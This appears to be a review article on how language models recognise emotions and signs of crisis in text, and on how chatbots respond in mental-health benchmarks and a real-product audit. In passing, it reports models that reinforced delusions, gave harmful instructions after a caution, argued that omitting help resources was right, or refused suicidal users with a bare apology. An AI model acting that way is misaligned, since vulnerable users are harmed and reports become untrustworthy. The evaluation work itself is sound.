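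The model's lead of eight could easily be chance, since tossing a coin 186 times would produce a gap at least that large more often than not. The experts could not tell the supposedly wrong answers from the right ones. They also disagreed with each other. All three made the same choice for only 36.2% of the posts, and their kappa was 0.21. Clinicians who judge risk disagree too. If the 213 posts are typical of all mismatches, GPT-4o's word either matched the writer's profile or seemed at least as good to the experts about 71% of the time, whereas the same answers had scored only 0.436.

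When the experts chose the writer's word over the model's, their most common reason by far was that it fitted other words in the post (101 times, against 58 for the model's). Being suitably specific was more often a reason for choosing the model's word (69 times, against 39 for the writer's), as was fitting a published definition of the emotion (57 against 25). Models sometimes give a more specific label than the writer does. In one post, the writer felt "upset" that a friend was growing close to someone else, and GPT-4o suggested "jealous".

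The experts also credited the model more often, by 37 to 20, with the intensity that people typically feel in such a situation. That is a doubtful advantage in mental health support, where a tool has to detect when someone is taking a situation worse than most people would. In one post in this group, a pupil who had nearly been sick in class and heard people giggle felt "humiliated". The model's word was "embarrassed", which might be how most people would feel.

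In this comparison, most of the models' words are plausible, so a low exact-word score does not show that they misunderstand emotions. But a plausible word may still be wrong for the person who wrote the post, and neither a model nor an expert can find that out from the text alone. A chatbot can ask the person, but a platform that only scores posts usually cannot, so it has less reason to rely on fine distinctions between emotions.

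### Comparing 640,000 answers with readers' votes

When readers disagree about a text, a single correct label hides that disagreement. Inoshita and colleagues therefore compared the spread of human labels with the spread of a model's answers. They took 2,000 comments from GoEmotions and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a dataset in which people rated English sentences for valence, arousal and dominance. Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) each answered 40 times per text, with varying amounts of randomness, for a total of 640,000 answers.

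The measure of difference between two spreads of labels was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the spreads are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If half the labels for a comment were "amusement" and half "annoyance", a model that always answered "annoyance" would score 0.31. On GoEmotions, the four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on that dataset, averaged 0.30. If some of the 2,000 comments were in RoBERTa's training data, its average makes it look better than it is. Part of the divergence is noise that no model could remove, because the votes of three to five people are a rough guide to what readers in general would say.

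However, noise cannot explain why the four prompted models still diverged by 0.31 to 0.56 on comments where all the human annotators agreed. RoBERTa diverged by only 0.10 on the same comments. The prompted models also had consistent biases. GPT-5.4-mini used the label "disapproval" much more often than people did, and "neutral" much less often. A moderation system with this bias would label ordinary remarks as hostile.

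The models did not become much less certain when people disagreed. The correlation between human and model uncertainty was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. If a developer asked a model the same question ten times and sent a text to an expert only when the answers varied, many texts that divide human readers would get ten identical answers and not reach the expert.

The models did best on emotions that have obvious marker words, such as "thanks" for gratitude. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion on how openly the wording expresses it, and this score correlated at 0.51 with how well the models tracked human labels. The score combines two measures, and the more literal one, the share of texts containing a word listed for the emotion, did not reliably predict the result by itself. Marker words are therefore probably only part of the explanation. The findings fit those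 of Li, Zhou and colleagues, whose readers and models did best on posts with explicit wording.

Results on EmoBank were similar. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 for valence, but only 0.34 for both arousal and dominance. It distinguished pleasant from unpleasant sentences far better than calm from agitated ones. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error of the four, but it did so by keeping its ratings near the middle of the scale. A system that never gives extreme ratings can have a low average error and still misjudge everyone in an extreme state.

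### Testing the 0.3 rule

Inoshita and colleagues used their findings to propose a rule for labeling emotions with language models. For each emotion, the user should rank a set of texts by the share of people who chose that emotion, rank them again by the share of the model's answers that included it, and correlate the two rankings. If the correlation is below 0.3, the model should not label that emotion without human validation. The table shows some of the correlations for GoEmotions.

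| Emotion | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.632 | 0.760 |
| Sadness | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.360 | 0.392 |
| Fear | 0.339 | 0.341 | 0.246 | 0.267 |
| Anger | 0.329 | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.358 |
| Disgust | 0.262 | 0.293 | 0.248 | 0.237 |
| Nervousness | 0.128 | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.121 |
| Grief | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.201 | 0.216 |
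| Labels below 0.3, out of 28 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 13 |

GPT-5.4-mini fails on 16 of the 28 labels. All four models fail on grief and nervousness, which a mental health tool would often encounter, and all four pass on sadness and anger, although Claude Haiku 4.5 only narrowly passes on anger. GPT-5.4-mini also passes on fear, but the two smaller open models fail on it, so a developer cannot assume that a pass for one model holds for another.

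Inoshita and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.3 as the cut-off, and some labels fall too close to it to classify with confidence. For GPT-5.4-mini, annoyance, excitement and neutral miss it by 0.005 or less, while surprise passes by 0.002. With 2,000 texts, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 in either direction, and nine of the 28 labels, including fear and anger, are within that distance of the cut-off. Of the three passing labels that matter most for distress, only sadness passes fairly securely.

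Rare emotions are even harder to judge. Only 23 of the 2,000 comments had a human label of grief, 26 had relief and 33 had pride, and Inoshita and colleagues advise caution with all three. When the human label often rests on one person's vote, a low correlation may be due to unreliable annotators. The results could also change if the list of emotions were divided differently. For example, nervousness and fear are similar, and if a developer merged them, both might pass.

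Passing is also a very low standard for a high-stakes use. At a correlation of 0.354, the model's ranking accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the human ranking. A better test would compare the model's correlation with how well one annotator's labels correlate with those of the others. If people reach 0.35 for grief, a model at 0.30 is nearly as good as the available readers, and having one more person check its labels would add little, but the same model is poor if people reach 0.70.

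The rule is still useful as a warning. A developer whose system clearly fails it on a label, as all four models do on nervousness, has good reason not to use that label unchecked. But the rule was written for labelling datasets, where errors can cancel out, and it compares models with readers, so developers cannot use it to decide when to act on one person's message.

### Why people rated GPT-4's labels highly

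Niu and colleagues reached a result more favourable to GPT-4. They showed people GPT-4's labels and existing human labels, without saying which was which, and asked which they agreed with more, rather than scoring GPT-4 against the human labels. The texts came from GoEmotions, from a set of tweets, and from ISEAR, an international survey in which people described emotional experiences. Fifty-nine people judged 990 texts and chose GPT-4's labels in 62% of votes. Fifty-three of the 59 preferred GPT-4's labels more often than not. The judges rated 24.3% of the human labels as more inaccurate than accurate, compared with 15.1% of GPT-4's.

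Those 990 texts were only the ones on which GPT-4 and the human labels differed, sometimes by a single label among several. When all three judges of a text felt confident about its emotion, they preferred the same labels only 40.5% of the time, compared with at least 25% expected by chance.

ISEAR is the most informative of the three sources because the writers labeled their own emotions about events they had lived through. GPT-4 gave the writer's label for 359 of 483 texts, or 74%. This is far above GPT-4o's 31% on exact words in EXPRESS, but ISEAR has only seven possible answers. On the other 124 texts, 60.7% of the judges' votes went to GPT-4's label over the writer's. The judges could not know the writer's feelings better than the writer did, so they were choosing the emotion that the description suggested to them, much as the experts did with EXPRESS.

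A model can therefore get high ratings from readers and still match human labels poorly. GoEmotions records what a few paid annotators chose from a long list, and some of those choices are careless. Niu and colleagues cite a study of four crowdsourcing platforms in which about half the participants failed at least one attention check. A model that disagrees with a careless label loses points even though most readers would agree with the model. This weakens the findings on the 640,000 answers but does not invalidate them, because carelessness is a poor explanation for the divergence on comments where every annotator agreed.

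A developer should choose the reference label to suit the use. If a platform wants to know how a post will strike other users, readers' votes are the right standard, and GPT-4 already did well by that standard in 2024. If a support tool tells people what they are feeling, it has to be judged against their own view.

### Why disgust is harder than fear

Models recognise some emotions much better than others. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) tested seven open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. The average F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, but 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise.

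Researchers studied how a language model names emotions in text using sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside a model into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond mainly to one emotion, and a researcher can switch them off to see whether the model's answer changes. Recognizing fear depended on a few strong features, while recognizing disgust depended on many weak ones that were often active together with those for anger. When the researchers copied the activity of disgust features from one text to another, the model often answered "anger".

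The researchers then trained the models to turn each of these features up or down, using only about 250 adjustable numbers per model. The score for disgust rose from 0.42 to 0.68 and that for surprise from 0.32 to 0.47, with smaller overall gains on two other datasets. The models evidently had information about disgust that they did not use in their answers. Making this change requires access to a model's internal workings, so developers who rent a closed model cannot do it.

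Weak, scattered features cannot be the full explanation. Sadness also depends on scattered features, yet the models recognise it well, and surprise has compact features but the worst score. Shu, Singh and ElSherief also acknowledge that some of the overlap may lie in the emotions themselves, since someone disgusted by another person's behaviour is often angry too. Fear and sadness are among the easier emotions to recognise, which is somewhat reassuring for mental health support. The confusion of disgust with anger is more worrying for moderators, because the two can call for different responses.

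### Results for newer models

EXPRESS tested models from 2024 and earlier, and the 640,000 answers came from small models. Two 2026 tests of larger, more recent models suggest that feelings the text does not name are still hard for models to identify.

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on expert-written questions in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57% to 60% on apparent emotions but only 32% to 38% on hidden ones. In Chinese, they scored about 67% on apparent emotions and 48% to 58% on hidden ones, so a result in one language is a poor guide to results in another. One question describes a junior employee whose senior colleague calls a proposal immature without saying why. The employee asks whether the colleague has specific suggestions. Most models labelled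 the emotion "grievance", but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. Some human readers would probably agree with the models, so these scores depend on the experts' judgement as much as the EXPRESS scores depend on the writers' judgement.

Skill at naming emotions did not carry over to conversation. GPT-5 had the highest English score for apparent emotions but came eighth out of nine when judges compared the models' replies in emotional conversations. Kimi K2, which scored 13 points lower on apparent emotions, came first.

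*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 from April 2026 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026, on 1,000 short scenes. Each scene describes, without emotion words, an event that pleases one person and upsets another. The model chooses one of five emotions for each person. GPT-5.5 came first with a macro-F1 of 67.3 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, scored 66.3, so models had barely improved on this task in more than a year.

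The two human annotators scored 93.0, but comparing the models with that score is unfair because it measures the annotators' first answers against an answer key they later settled together. Before that discussion, they agreed with each other on 83.9% of the positive emotions and 88.5% of the negative ones. The models still fall short of those agreement rates, but by less than they fall short of 93.0.

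Small classifiers did much worse on these scenes. One scored 79.6 on GoEmotions comments with the same ten emotions but 29.0 on the scenes, not far above chance. Inoshita and colleagues recommend fine-tuned classifiers when labelled data from the right setting are available, and their results support this. But a classifier trained on text in which people state their feelings may fail when someone only describes what happened, as people in distress often do.

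GPT-5.5 was better at recognising negative emotions (average F1 score 76.5) than positive ones (58.1), which partly favours mental health use. It scored highest on fear, at 89.3. Its main problem was overusing another label, "relief", which it chose in about half of the scenes, while the annotators did so in 22%. It also missed four fifths of the cases of joy. Because the prompt specified which person was pleased and which was upset, the test cannot show whether GPT-5.5 would mistake despair for relief, the error that would matter in the message about the dog.

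## Tests of distress recognition in messages and simulated conversations

Researchers use clinicians' labels as the standard for distress detection, both in single messages and in whole conversations, because clinicians judge crises and risk as part of their work. Distress detection also has a narrower aim than identifying a writer's exact emotion, such as relief or despair, on which readers may never agree.

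### Clinicians' labels for single posts

*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from Reddit forums about suicide, self-harm, abuse and general mental health. Four mental health professionals labelled 600 of the posts as a test set, using seven types of crisis. Two of the types cover suicidal thoughts, which are "active" if the writer mentions intent, a method or preparation, and "passive" if the writer wishes to be dead but describes no plan. Each label also records whether the crisis is ongoing or past, because abuse happening now calls for a faster response than abuse that ended ten years ago.

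Fifteen models then labelled the same posts. GPT-5 was among the best, with these results:

| Crisis type | Ongoing cases | Sensitivity | Precision | Past cases | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, active | 54 | 91% | 89% | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Suicidal thoughts, passive | 77 | 84% | 89% | 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Self-harm | 74 | 93% | 87% | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Domestic violence | 25 | 92% | 61% | 33 | 76% | 93% |
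| Rape | 11 | 100% | 69% | 62 | 87% | 98% |
| Sexual harassment | 25 | 100% | 74% | 38 | 82% | 76% |
| Child abuse | 9 | 78% | 54% | 31 | 87% | 54% |

GPT-5 found most of the ongoing cases, but some of the percentages are based on very few posts. Even for ongoing active suicidal thoughts, where it found 49 of 54 cases, the true sensitivity could be between about 80% and 96%. Precision was lowest for child abuse. The clinicians used that label only when the perpetrator was an adult, while the models also applied it to incidents between children of similar ages.

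In some errors, the model picks a neighbouring label. When GPT-5 labels passive suicidal thoughts as active, for example, its score drops for both labels, although either one would bring up a help banner. Readers can also use the published scores for a simpler count of how often a model detected any crisis.

| Model | Crisis posts caught, of 414 | Other posts left alone, of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 403 (97%) | 163 (88%) |
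| Claude Sonnet 4 | 404 (98%) | 158 (85%) |
| Majority vote of these two and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 410 (99%) | 160 (86%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 304 (73%) | 169 (91%) |

The large models missed very few crises. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, missed more than a quarter of them, so a developer who picks a small model to save money needs to test it separately. Further training does not always improve sensitivity. When Byun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 4,200 posts that other models had labelled, the share of posts on which it exactly matched the clinicians' labels rose from 73% to 78%, but its average sensitivity across the labels fell by more than three percentage points.

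GPT-5's specificity of 88% is too pessimistic an estimate for a large platform, because the posts without a crisis came from the same forums as the crisis posts and many of their writers were unhappy. Most messages to a chatbot are about recipes or homework and should be much easier to recognize as non-crisis. If specificity did stay at 88%, GPT-5's flags would have a precision of about 1% at OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%.

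A more serious limit, for anyone worried about missed cues, is that the clinicians labelled a post only if it contained clear signs of a crisis. They would probably have marked the message about the dog as "no crisis", and a system that flagged it would have lost points for a false alarm. High scores therefore show that a model detects crises that people describe, but are little evidence that it notices hints. The labels may also favour GPT-5 and Claude slightly, because a psychologist rechecked 131 posts on which both models had disagreed with the original label, but nobody rechecked posts on which the models and the first clinician might have made the same mistake.

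Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer for 14 of the 600 posts because Google's content filter blocked them. A developer who uses such a model as a detector has to decide how to handle blocked posts, since they may well describe serious harm.

### Messages that do not give a reason

Most people in distress write less fully to a chatbot than they would to a support forum. Some only ask a question, and their reason for asking is the warning sign. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) examined how models label and reply to such messages, using 2,252 examples drawn from 239,000 user inputs in 12 public datasets.

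Four experts labelled 206 of the 2,252 messages, choosing between six types of crisis and "no crisis". Their agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.55). They had the most difficulty distinguishing an anxiety crisis from ordinary anxiety. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts slightly more (0.65) than they agreed with each other, so the team used it to label the other 2,046 messages. The experts checked this method only on the smaller set, so the remaining labels rest on a single model.

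Five models then replied to each message three times, with no earlier conversation as context. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol that psychologists helped write. The overall share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These figures understate how often the models replied harmfully to messages that showed a crisis, because 60% of the messages showed none. On messages about self-harm, the harmful share was 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. On messages about suicidal thoughts, it was 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast, about 1% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.35% for GPT-5-nano. Most of the models did best on anxiety crises and substance abuse.

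Models that rarely gave harmful replies did not always give good support. GPT-4o-mini often told suicidal users that it was sorry and could not help, then suggested a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal users scored in the middle of the scale. Some of the worst replies from Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout began with a short caution, then gave instructions for the harmful act. An automatic check that only looked for a warning would have passed these replies.

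When people asked for risky information without saying why, all five models were more likely to answer neutrally, or even give instructions, than to ask whether the person was safe. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues do not give separate rates for direct and indirect messages, so the size of the difference between the two is unknown. The models date from 2024 or 2025.

The tests showed that a model could label a message as a sign of crisis and still answer it badly. For labelling, the model received definitions and an instruction to look for a crisis, but for the reply it received only the user's message. A model that can detect a risk may therefore fail to do so unless the prompt tells it to look. Developers could partly address this by running detection as a separate step and making the reply depend on its result.

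### Simulated users in crisis

Single-message tests cannot show whether a chatbot detects a risk that emerges gradually or gives in to repeated pressure from a user. Conversations with real people in crisis would show this, but exposing them to an untested system would be unethical. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, which are language models playing people in distress.

The research organisation Transluce published a large test in August 2026. It wrote profiles of 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood), many of them designed as difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach another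 person. More than 30 clinical experts helped to define the behaviours, but only half of the 14 have well-understood effects on people in crisis.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models also almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, and they referred users to human support much more often. Because old and new models faced the same simulated users, the improvement is probably real. The percentages do not estimate how often these failures occur with actual users, most of whom are less difficult than the simulated ones. The newest models still vary widely, so a developer cannot assume that a recent model is safe.

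Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped write a story about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user. A few helped with farewell notes to relatives. As with unexplained questions, the request looks ordinary, and the danger depends on who is making it.

Transluce also compared models accessed through developer APIs with the public chatbot apps, and found that the apps were generally no safer except for their help banners. It could test the older models only through the API, so its results for GPT-4o may differ from what people experienced in ChatGPT.

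Other tests with simulated users have produced different results about how well models perform. *K-Bench* (2026) covers suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse in conversations of up to 20 turns, and reports that current models can perform "remarkably well". Less than a year earlier, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) found in *MindEval* that 12 leading models all averaged below 4 out of 6. Scores fell further in longer conversations and with users whose symptoms were severe, and larger models were not reliably better. Some of the difference is probably due to progress, but the tests also have different standards. *K-Bench* concentrates on handling high-risk situations, while Pombal and colleagues scored models as something close to therapists and marked them down for habits such as agreeing too readily, so a model can do well on *K-Bench* and badly on *MindEval*.

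OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for concentrating on emergencies and for scoring every conversation against the same broad criteria. OpenAI developed its own benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts, and it includes everyday stress, difficult relationships and worry about someone else. This wider range makes it possible to detect when a chatbot treats ordinary sadness as an emergency. According to a machine-written news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark has 5,262 weighted scoring criteria and 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, whereas many of the other tests use only English.

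### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do after they recognise a crisis. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Of these, 299 have one message and nearly all the rest have three. Every conversation has its own checklist of about ten criteria, such as giving the number of the American crisis line. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria and added many more. They also weighted each criterion by importance.

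Three language models decided by majority vote which criteria each reply met. The best of the 25 tested models, Muse Spark 1.2, received 88.4% of the available weight, and the median model received 71.4%. Results differed greatly between parts of the task.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
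| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models rarely said anything harmful, but many did too little to help. Several were compassionate but offered few practical steps for getting through the next hour. Scores barely rose when the danger was more pressing, averaging 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves and 71.9% for users already doing so. The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that drafted the checklists had instructions to include a disclaimer in every one. Clinicians may not have asked for it so often.

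The study's best-known result is that in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its reply then missed at least one criterion about sources of help (12,824 of 36,337 conversations across all models and runs). The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

Most users in the third of cases scored as failures were still offered some help. Of the 200 failures the team examined, 94.5% offered some route to another person and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The guidance was usually generic or incomplete, such as a general helpline where the clinician wanted a more specific service. Only 5.5% of the failures offered no route, which is about 2% of the recognised crises. In 12.5% of the failures, the chatbot had offered a route earlier in the conversation but left it out of the final reply, the only one scored. Whether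 a chatbot should repeat a helpline number in each message is debatable. Nix's report that chatbots often spot distress but fail to refer people to help therefore holds for these models, but in a milder form.

The gap still matters for anyone who sets a standard. The 25 models each replied three times to the 713 conversations that had criteria for both recognition and help, giving 53,475 replies. A standard that scored only recognition would pass 68% of these replies, while one that also required them to meet every help criterion would pass 44%. One model missed help criteria in 15.9% of the crises it recognised and another in 69.6%, but a developer who tested only recognition would not see this difference. A standard should also distinguish replies that give no route to help from those that give the second-best phone number, because the first failure is much worse.

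Models seem able to include the things they leave out. For criteria that a model had failed, Rein and colleagues showed the model its own reply next to one that met the criterion. The model nearly always identified the reply that met the criterion when the criterion was revealed, but usually chose its own when it was not. Criteria that followed this pattern accounted for 85% of the weight the models had lost. In 39% of the cases about sources of help, the models produced arguments that leaving the item out was right. These arguments may sometimes be sound, and part of the preference was about style, since models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it. A developer who wants particular help in every reply should probably specify it rather than rely on the model's judgement.

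Recognition is also harder to score from a reply than from a label. Three clinicians who judged a sample of replies gave the same verdict on only 75% of the recognition criteria, the lowest figure for any part of the task. The instructions did not specify whether a reply must state that the user may be in danger or only act accordingly. A strict judge could therefore fail a chatbot that immediately asks "Are you safe right now?", even though the question shows that it recognized a possible danger.

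Longer answers also tend to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply had 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a rough correction for length moved it from first to seventh. The correction may be too severe, because a safety plan takes many words to write out. But the checklists do not measure whether someone in acute distress would read a reply that long.

One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. These were failures, but a test of refusals would have counted them as successes. The filter stopped 34.2% of the conversations in which a user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

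### Timing and omission over many sessions

A reply that suits a user during a crisis may no longer be appropriate a week later. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, studied this problem with an assistant that keeps a memory of its user. They built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 volunteers, varying each user's tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 profiles. Each simulation lasted 60 sessions and followed one of three conditions. In two of them, the user had a crisis halfway through involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, and then either returned to the subject later or never mentioned it again. In the third, there was no crisis. With three conditions and three types of crisis, the profiles produced 14,256 simulations.

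Three mental health professionals helped the team decide what advice suits each stage of recovery. In the acute stage, a person needs help calming down and staying safe. Later, the assistant can connect them with continuing support, and later still it can encourage long-term care. Advice is premature if, for example, the assistant suggests building new routines while the person is still shaken. It lags if the assistant keeps offering breathing exercises to someone who has asked how to find a therapist.

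After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar calm periods of the same simulations. Premature advice was most common for users who had stalled, meaning they became upset again and withdrew. Lagging advice was a particular problem after anxiety crises, when the assistant often kept acting as if the emergency had not ended. The assistant gave advice in 65% of its turns with users who had an upset tone, compared with 69% to 73% for the other tones, so two people with the same need could get different support because of how they wrote.

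Omissions were far more common than bad advice. The clinicians found something unproductive in only about 2% of sessions. But when the user did not bring up the crisis again, they found that expected support was missing in 59% of the sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. When the user returned to it, the figures were 31%, 38% and 67%. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps.

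Those rates depend on a judgement about privacy as well as safety. Min and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not want a chatbot to reopen a painful subject, and a user who never mentions the crisis again may be one of them. The study also tested only one assistant, based on the open model Gemma 4 31B, and its memory system may not work like those in commercial products, so the numbers should not be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The method is still a useful example for developers of tools with memory, because each of these replies could look fine to judges who see only one message at a time.

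### Strains in the therapy relationship

People sometimes go quiet, agree too politely or change the subject when a conversation isn't helping them. These can be signs of a strain in the relationship, which psychotherapists call a rupture. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each illustrating one or two types of rupture from a published rating manual. They asked 22 mental health experts and three models to name the type. Each expert saw seven conversations.

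| | Correct broad category (of 6) | Correct specific type (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 100% | 90.5% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% |

The conversations were based on the manual's own definitions, so the test partly measures how well someone knows the manual. The models' higher scores in the table therefore don't, on their own, show that they understand strained conversations better than therapists do. Experts who were familiar with the manual chose the correct category 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the others, while years of clinical experience made no clear difference. In one conversation, all seven experts read a user's short answers as withdrawal, but the answer key listed defensiveness, so the key may be wrong.

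Models and experts also explained their answers differently. Models usually quoted a phrase and matched it to a category. Experts combined what the user said with changes across the conversation, and often wanted information that the text did not contain. One expert noted that short answers may signal disengagement or may just be how that person always writes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models relied on explicit cues, which is plausible, although a model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer. A stronger test would remove those cues and check whether the scores fell.

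Naming the rupture correctly did not lead to a good repair. The experts rated the models' suggested replies as only moderately effective and often found that they moved to problem-solving too quickly. The models also relied on a few strategies. Gemini proposed changing the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations, and ChatGPT validated the user's defensive reaction in 10. The experts used all ten strategies in the manual, often several for one conversation. A real user who has just been misunderstood may leave before the chatbot can try again, so a tool for repeated support needs to be tested on how well it repairs ruptures as well as on whether it labels them correctly.

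### What simulated users and automated judges can show

The main advantage of simulated users is control. A developer can run the same profile against last month's model and this month's, or change only the user's tone, without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad reply. Min and colleagues consider simulation much better at showing what an AI system would do than what a person would do. It cannot show whether a real user would call the helpline, stop writing or feel worse the next morning. It also cannot provide a base rate, because the researchers decide how many of the simulated users are in crisis.

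Realism is difficult to check. In the study with 22 volunteers, reviewers judged 87.9% of the simulated messages to be consistent with the user's profile, compared with 88.0% of the volunteers' own messages. This shows that the software imitated the volunteers' everyday style, but not how they would behave in a crisis, because the crisis messages came from scripts. *K-Bench* went further by comparing its simulated patients with real conversations between people and AI systems. In DistressBench, the user's later messages are fixed in advance, so they are the same whether the previous reply was excellent or poor.

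A test can also include many conversations but few users. Transluce's 50,000 conversations came from 157 profiles, and repeated runs of one profile are not independent cases. If a model handled all 157 profiles without a serious failure, up to about 2% of similar users might still trigger one, by the rule of three. Even that estimate assumes the profiles are a random sample of the product's users, which they are not.

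Automated judges make tests on this scale affordable, and on well-defined criteria they can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. In DistressBench, the average kappa between a panel of three models and individual clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. Rein and colleagues warn against concluding that the panel has more expertise, since a majority vote smooths out individual errors. They also found only weak evidence that a high total score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply, despite the agreement on single criteria.

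Judges are more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether a model is good enough. When the team replaced all three judges, the order of the 25 models hardly changed, but the median score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. With a pass mark of 70%, the median model would pass with the original judges and fail with the new ones. Any rule that sets a minimum score therefore also has to specify the judges.

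The three clinicians agreed well on the final replies, but when they rated the safety of each turn in a conversation, they agreed hardly more than would be expected by chance (kappa 0.03). The team therefore dropped its plan to measure at which turn a model starts to go wrong. An automated judge would still have scored every turn, and without the clinicians' ratings nobody would have known how little those scores meant.

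Rare failures are also hard for a judge to measure, because base rates affect judges as well as detectors. GPT-5-nano's harmful share of 0.26% amounts to about 16 of its 6,132 replies, and a judge that wrongly marked one good reply in 400 as harmful would add about 15 false verdicts. On a sample that experts also scored, the judge came within one point of an expert's rating 84% of the time, while two experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. One point on that five-point scale can separate a harmful reply from a merely poor one. A person should read every reply the judge marks as harmful and a sample of those it passes, since a judge that relies on explicit wording may miss the same hint the chatbot missed.

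## Evidence from mental health tools in real use

Conversations from a working product contain what real users write, including hints that researchers would not think to put in tests with simulated users. But the company behind the product usually holds the records and decides what to count.

### The audit of Ash

The company Slingshot AI built Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash to find out how often someone at risk of suicide or self-harm received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

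Ash has two ways of detecting such a person. The conversational model, which Slingshot trained on therapy transcripts, should detect the risk and mention a crisis line in its reply. Separately, a classifier reads the user's messages. The developers tuned its first-stage model for high sensitivity, so it also flags harmless messages. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and removes false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The banner does not depend on the conversational model, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see it while the conversation continues as before.

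The team drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language-model judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team set aside the conversations that the classifier had also flagged, because those users had seen a banner. Two psychologists read the rest and decided whether the risk was real and, if so, whether Ash itself had offered crisis resources. A third psychologist settled their few disagreements.

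| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts needed for review | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, the conversational model had compensated for the classifier's miss. The other three involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but named no helpline. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without giving a helpline number, and the user later left a comment thanking it. The paper's main result is this failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800 flagged conversations.

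### Conversations that nobody read

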